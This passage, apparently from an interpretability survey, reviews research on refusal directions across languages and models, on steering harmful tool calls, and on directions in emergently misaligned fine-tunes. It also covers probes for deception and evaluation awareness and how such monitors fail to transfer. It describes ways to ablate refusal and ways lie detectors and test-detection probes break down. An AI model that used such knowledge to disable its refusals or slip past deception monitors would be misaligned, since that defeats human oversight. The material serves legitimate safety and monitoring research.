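The definition of independence is slightly too strict because cosine depends on the length of the whole activation. For example, the activation (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.8 with the second axis. Ablating the first coordinate leaves (0, 4), which raises the cosine to 1 even though the second coordinate hasn't changed. This matters little when each direction accounts for a small share of the activation's length. Wollschläger and colleagues aimed for approximate independence on harmful requests and found several directions that each affected refusal but barely affected one another. The directions' effects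 added up, which suggests that they belong to different mechanisms.

Representational independence and interchangeability are different criteria, and two units can meet both. Suppose a toy model refuses whenever 3r + 3s is at least 3, where r is 1 on requests about weapons and s is 1 on requests about fraud. Copying a 1 into either unit makes the model refuse a harmless request. If the hypothesis predicts only that the model refuses, the units are interchangeable and count as one concept. But they are also independent, because ablating r never changes s.

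Independence doesn't show that two directions represent different concepts either. If r and s were identical detectors of harmful requests that the model computed in parallel, ablating one would still leave the other unchanged. The finding shows that a single behaviour can involve more than one feature, but not how many concepts those features represent. It also complicates comparisons between models, because a researcher who takes one refusal direction from each model may pick two that don't match, even if the models' full sets of refusal directions do.

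### Refusal across languages and architectures

Transfer between languages needs no alignment map, because the same network processes every language. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) took refusal directions from English and from three other languages in which models reliably refuse, and tested them in other languages. According to Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, those directions transferred almost perfectly and were roughly parallel, but the models often separated harmful from harmless requests poorly outside English.

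Ivanova repeated the tests on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with three languages with little training data: Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Directions from English and Belarusian produced 56–100% of the largest possible change in refusal in most languages, but the Belarusian direction produced only 13% in Bashkir. Her figures imply that the Tajik direction produced about 30% of the possible change in English and 63% in Belarusian, although she concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusal in any language.

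At the layer Ivanova tested, the Bashkir direction had a cosine of about −0.01 with the English one, but the Bashkir direction was closer to English at later layers and the Tajik direction was closer at earlier layers. Comparing directions at a single layer could therefore miss a shared signal. The model also separated harmful from harmless requests much less cleanly in Bashkir (0.046) than in English (0.356), on a scale where 1 means perfect separation. Strengthening refusal with the English direction removed nearly all harmful answers in Belarusian and a little over half in Bashkir and Tajik. The direction's effect on refusal is thus more widely shared across languages than the ability to detect harm, so a steering result in a new language is weak evidence of whether a monitor will work there.

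*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that fills in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Its refusal directions transferred from English to Chinese and from Chinese to English. The best direction had no measurable effect when copied into Llama 3 8B, which writes from left to right. Shnaidman and colleagues see this as a sign that the representation depends on the architecture. But they used no alignment map, so the transfer could fail even if both models had the same feature. Bello and colleagues used a map when they successfully transferred refusal directions between two Gemma models.

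### Carrying safety interventions to larger models

Oozeer and colleagues (2025) showed that learned maps can transfer general safety interventions from smaller language models to larger ones. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this extends to harmful tool calls, such as filtering job candidates by the income of their neighbourhood. A model can propose such a call even while refusing the request in words.

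They sampled four responses to each request and recorded the share z that contained a harmful call. The direction was the average over requests of

(z − z̄)h

where h is the activation before the response and z̄ is the mean of z. They fitted a linear map to the larger model on harmless inputs only and transferred the direction by the steering rule. They also chose the strength of the intervention separately for each receiving model, and allowed accuracy on legitimate tool use to fall by at most five percentage points during this selection.

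Steering away from harmful calls reduced them by 7.7 points in a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model and by 35.2 points in Llama 3.1 70B. The third receiver, Qwen3.5-27B, made too few harmful calls for selecting a steering strength. Steering toward harmful calls increased them in all three models. The transferred direction had a larger effect than the receiving model's own direction in Qwen, and a smaller effect in the other two.

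This is good evidence that a transferred direction can control behaviour, but it doesn't show that the direction represents harmful intent. Random directions changed the rates by at most 1.6 points. However, when Bonás and colleagues shuffled the labels before computing the direction, it increased harmful calls in Llama 70B by 46.5 points, compared with 27.5 with the correct labels. A shuffled-label direction is still a combination of activations from real tool requests, so it probably lies along directions in which those activations vary a lot, unlike a random one. The size of the effect also depended on which language model judged the calls, ranging from 12.4 to 38.6 points for steering away from harm in Llama 70B.

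Similarity between directions did not predict effect size either. Of the three smaller models, Ministral had the highest average cosine between directions across languages (0.90) but the smallest effects.

### Directions in misaligned fine-tunes

Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice or insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It is a convenient case for testing whether models share concepts, because fine-tunes of one base model keep roughly the same axes in activation space.

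Soligo and colleagues (2025) extracted a misalignment direction from each of several emergently misaligned models. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) note in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* that interventions based on one model's direction also suppressed misalignment in another.

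Li, Dai and colleagues found that this convergence depends on the training data. In an Olmo model with 32 billion parameters, the cosine between the directions from medical and financial advice was 0.77, but the cosine between those from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. In a Qwen model, rewriting the medical advice as code alone reduced the cosine with the original direction to 0.46. Part of the direction therefore reflects the format of the training data.

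An intervention led to the same conclusion. Removing the medical Olmo model's own misalignment direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model instead raised them to 15.28%, so reusing that direction as a safeguard would have made the medical model more misaligned.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) used a different method and found more in common between domains. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The response was identical, so the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Across four domains, including code, the resulting subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, where identical subspaces would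 score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. Three models that other researchers had fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports advice shared a direction with a similarity of 0.90, against a baseline of 0.11.

Projecting the subspace out of the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while projecting out a random subspace had no such effect. But projecting out the first subspace also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so that subspace isn't specific to broad misalignment.

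Nadaf's results may be consistent with those of Li, Dai and colleagues. Nadaf took subspaces from a model before any harmful fine-tuning and held the text constant. Li, Dai and colleagues compared directions from models after fine-tuning, and those directions can also reflect topic and format. Nadaf's figure of 0.90 covers only models trained on advice, and Li, Dai and colleagues also found high similarity in that group.

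Haseeb and Tahir tested parts of the network rather than directions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on medical, financial and sports advice and ranked the attention heads by how far each moved the base model towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. They then copied those heads' outputs from one fine-tune into another and measured how much the receiving model preferred a fixed misaligned answer to an aligned one. The share of the heads' effect that the donor restored is

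(preference with donor's heads − preference with base model's heads) / (own preference − preference with base model's heads)

For the financial model, the average preference was −0.107 with the base model's heads, −0.037 with the medical model's and 0.013 with its own. The medical model's heads therefore raised the preference by 0.070 over the base model's, compared with 0.120 for the financial model's own heads, a ratio of about 0.58. Averaging the ratio over prompts gave 0.59 for this pair and between 0.83 and 1.19 for the other five.

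Haseeb and Tahir describe this as partial functional interchangeability. In this same-input swap, the donor and receiver process the same text, so the copied values differ from the base model's because of fine-tuning, not because the text contains more misalignment. Anything the fine-tunes have in common could therefore contribute to the result, much as shared style could in Grant's comparison of toxic models. Using a harmless medical fine-tune as the donor would have helped separate misalignment from the effects of advice training. The test also used only nine prompts, and the medical model wrote the answers.

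### Monitors that survive a change of model

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, transferred probes without fitting a map. They used the anchor method from the section on geometry, but measured the angles over all of a model's layers at once. If g(x) joins the activations from every layer on input x into one long vector, and a₁ to aₖ are the anchors, the description of x is

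R(x) = [angle(g(x), g(a₁)), …, angle(g(x), g(aₖ))]

This list has k entries in every model, so a probe trained on it in one model can run without changes in another. The new model only has to process the anchors once, and the anchors need no labels.

The method was tested on six models. In one task, the probe predicted whether a separate safety classifier would judge the model's response unsafe. In another, it predicted which of two answers to a question was correct. The table shows AUROC as a percentage, where 50 is equivalent to guessing. In each case, the transferred probe is the one that worked best on the other models with available labels.

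| Dataset | Probe from the same model | Transferred probe | Share of advantage over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (safety) | 94.9 | 86.4 | 81% |
| Toxic-chat (safety) | 87.5 | 83.6 | 90% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 96.2 | 96.2 | 100% |
| SciQ (science) | 99.4 | 99.3 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 89.1 | 73.1 | 59% |

The TruthfulQA result shows that a failed transfer does not necessarily mean a concept is absent. Probes trained and tested on the same model predicted the correct answer well, so the information was there, but the models organised it less similarly than they did for MMLU and SciQ.

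Further training can also undermine a monitor. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) applied six training methods to three small models and measured how well a linear probe could distinguish responses that people preferred from ones they rejected. KTO and GRPO improved the probe's accuracy, PPO and SimPO changed it little, and DPO and ORPO reduced it in Llama and Qwen. The effects varied between model families, so a monitor needs retesting after each round of training, even if the model's behaviour has improved.

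### Is it truth, lying or deception?

Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness probes transferred well between model families, but the study used only true and false answers to questions. Tests on other texts show that this result may not generalize.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on different kinds of true and false text in Llama 3.3 70B and tested each probe on the other kinds. A probe trained on lies that the study calls expectation-inverted had an AUROC of about 0.28 on a dataset of several other types of truth, meaning it ranked about 72% of true–false pairs the wrong way round. Probes trained on sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, also failed on that dataset. But a probe trained on all the kinds of text together did well on each of them. Some directions are therefore general, and a probe trained on one kind of lie may miss them. Chat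 training also made sycophantic lying less similar to the other types, so a truth probe can cover different types in a base model and its chat version.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compared lies a model tells unprompted with lies it tells on instruction. At the layer with the best overall results, a probe trained on spontaneous lies classified instructed ones with 98% accuracy. A probe trained on prompts that asked for a lie reached 87% on spontaneous lies at that layer, but only 50% at two earlier layers. The second probe was trained on the prompt rather than the response, so its lower accuracy may come from that difference as well as from the kind of lie.

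Perfect transfer can be just as ambiguous. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about geography in a small Qwen model, and the probe separated lies from honest answers about science and history without error. But all the lies followed one template, and the paper lists it as a possibility that the probe learned the template. This feature would be easy to match in a second model that had read the same template.

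*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluated eight earlier probes on answers from models playing characters who hold false beliefs, which separates saying something false from trying to deceive. The probes differed mainly in their training data, and some that developers presented as deception probes had effectively learned from examples of lying in general. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested probes on ten datasets with different types of deception and argues for choosing a probe to suit the type. It calculates the upper limit for this approach by picking the best probe on each test dataset. A real monitor would do worse because its probe has to be chosen in advance.

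### Evaluation awareness

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only when tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) used linear probes to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in 35 models from seven families, with an AUROC of up to 0.86. But adding the corresponding direction at a single layer changed the behavioural measure by at most 0.017 in the three models tested. The paper concludes that an effective intervention has to act on several layers, so the single-layer result alone doesn't show that the models ignore this information.

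It is also uncertain what such probes detect. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) wrote deployment-type requests in benchmark format. Standard probes classified more than 94% of them as tests at every layer, because tests in the training data always looked like benchmarks. Training the probes on pairs that separated format from context fixed the problem. If a standard probe kept all its accuracy when transferred between two models, that would show that both models recognise benchmark formatting.

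### A protocol for a deception feature

Suppose a team has found a direction in model A that seems to represent deception and wants to know whether model B shares the concept. Here deception means trying to mislead someone by stating something the model represents as false. The team would run the tests that take less work first, because a failure there can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Write down the intended use, the permitted maps and the pass marks before looking at B. The pass mark here is 80% of what B's own probe or direction achieves.
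2. Collect texts in which deception varies independently of falsehood, role-play, instructions to lie, topic, format and length. Keep one type of deception aside for the end.
3. Train a probe in each model and test it on these texts. Repeat the training with different examples, to see how much two directions from one model differ.
4. Test in each model separately whether swapping the feature has the predicted effect.
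5. Fit linear maps in both directions on neutral texts and on texts about other concepts. Measure how well they predict activations on the deception texts.
6. Transfer the probe and the steering direction, each by its own rule, and compare them with B's own.
7. Swap the feature between the models in both directions, with the controls from the section on false matches.
8. Predict the results for the type of deception kept aside, then run the test.

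The fourth step needs a prediction that distinguishes deception from rival concepts. Suppose the model plays a character who knows that some keys are in a drawer. In the base run, another character asks where the keys are, and the model answers honestly. In the source run, which uses an unrelated scene, the model lies about a flat battery. The team copies the candidate subspace from the source run into the base run, reads the model's answer, and then has the model fetch the keys.

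| What the subspace holds | Answer about the keys | Where the model looks |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to deceive | A false place | The drawer |
| A false belief | A false place | That false place |
| The source's answer | Something about a battery | The drawer |
| A manner of speaking | The drawer, in a different voice | The drawer |
| Nothing that affects behaviour | The drawer | The drawer |

If several directions in A pass, the team should check whether they are representationally independent and compare the whole set with B's.

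For the fifth step, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) recommends aligning only the part of the activation that the probes can see, instead of the full hidden state, and checking that the texts used to build the map cover the monitor's intended use. The sixth step should include a direction computed from shuffled labels, because of the result in Llama 70B. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) evaluates one alignment on both probing and steering, and connects many layers at once, which reduces the risk of comparing the wrong pair of layers.

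A monitor's alarm threshold also needs checking in B, because AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. A transfer that adds the same amount to every score leaves AUROC unchanged but can make A's threshold useless in B. Even a good threshold can produce mostly false alarms when deception is rare. If 1 answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and the monitor catches 90% of those while flagging 1% of honest answers, it will raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones per 100,000 answers.

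The results would license different conclusions:

| Result | What the team may conclude |
|---|---|
| A's probe fails once role-play or format varies independently | The feature represents a correlate. There is no deception feature to match yet. |
| The probe transfers, but steering does not | The monitor is usable in B for the tested types of deception, with a new threshold. |
| Steering transfers, but the probe does not | The vector is usable in B at the tested strengths. B needs its own monitor. |
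| Neither transfers, although B's own probe and direction work | The maps or layers may be at fault. This isn't evidence that B lacks the concept. |
| B's own probe and swaps both fail | The team found no linear deception feature at the layers it tested. |
| Probe, steering and all swaps pass, including on the type kept aside | A and B share a deception feature for these tasks, maps, interventions and tolerances. |

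Suppose B's own probe has an AUROC of 0.94 on the varied texts and the transferred probe has 0.90. The transferred probe keeps 91% of the advantage over chance, so it passes. In steering, the transferred direction has 60% of the effect of B's own direction, while a second direction computed in B from other texts has 90%. The team may reuse the transferred probe as a monitor but should steer B with its own direction. If fitting the maps on more relevant texts raised the transferred direction's effect to 85%, the team could go on to the swaps between the models.
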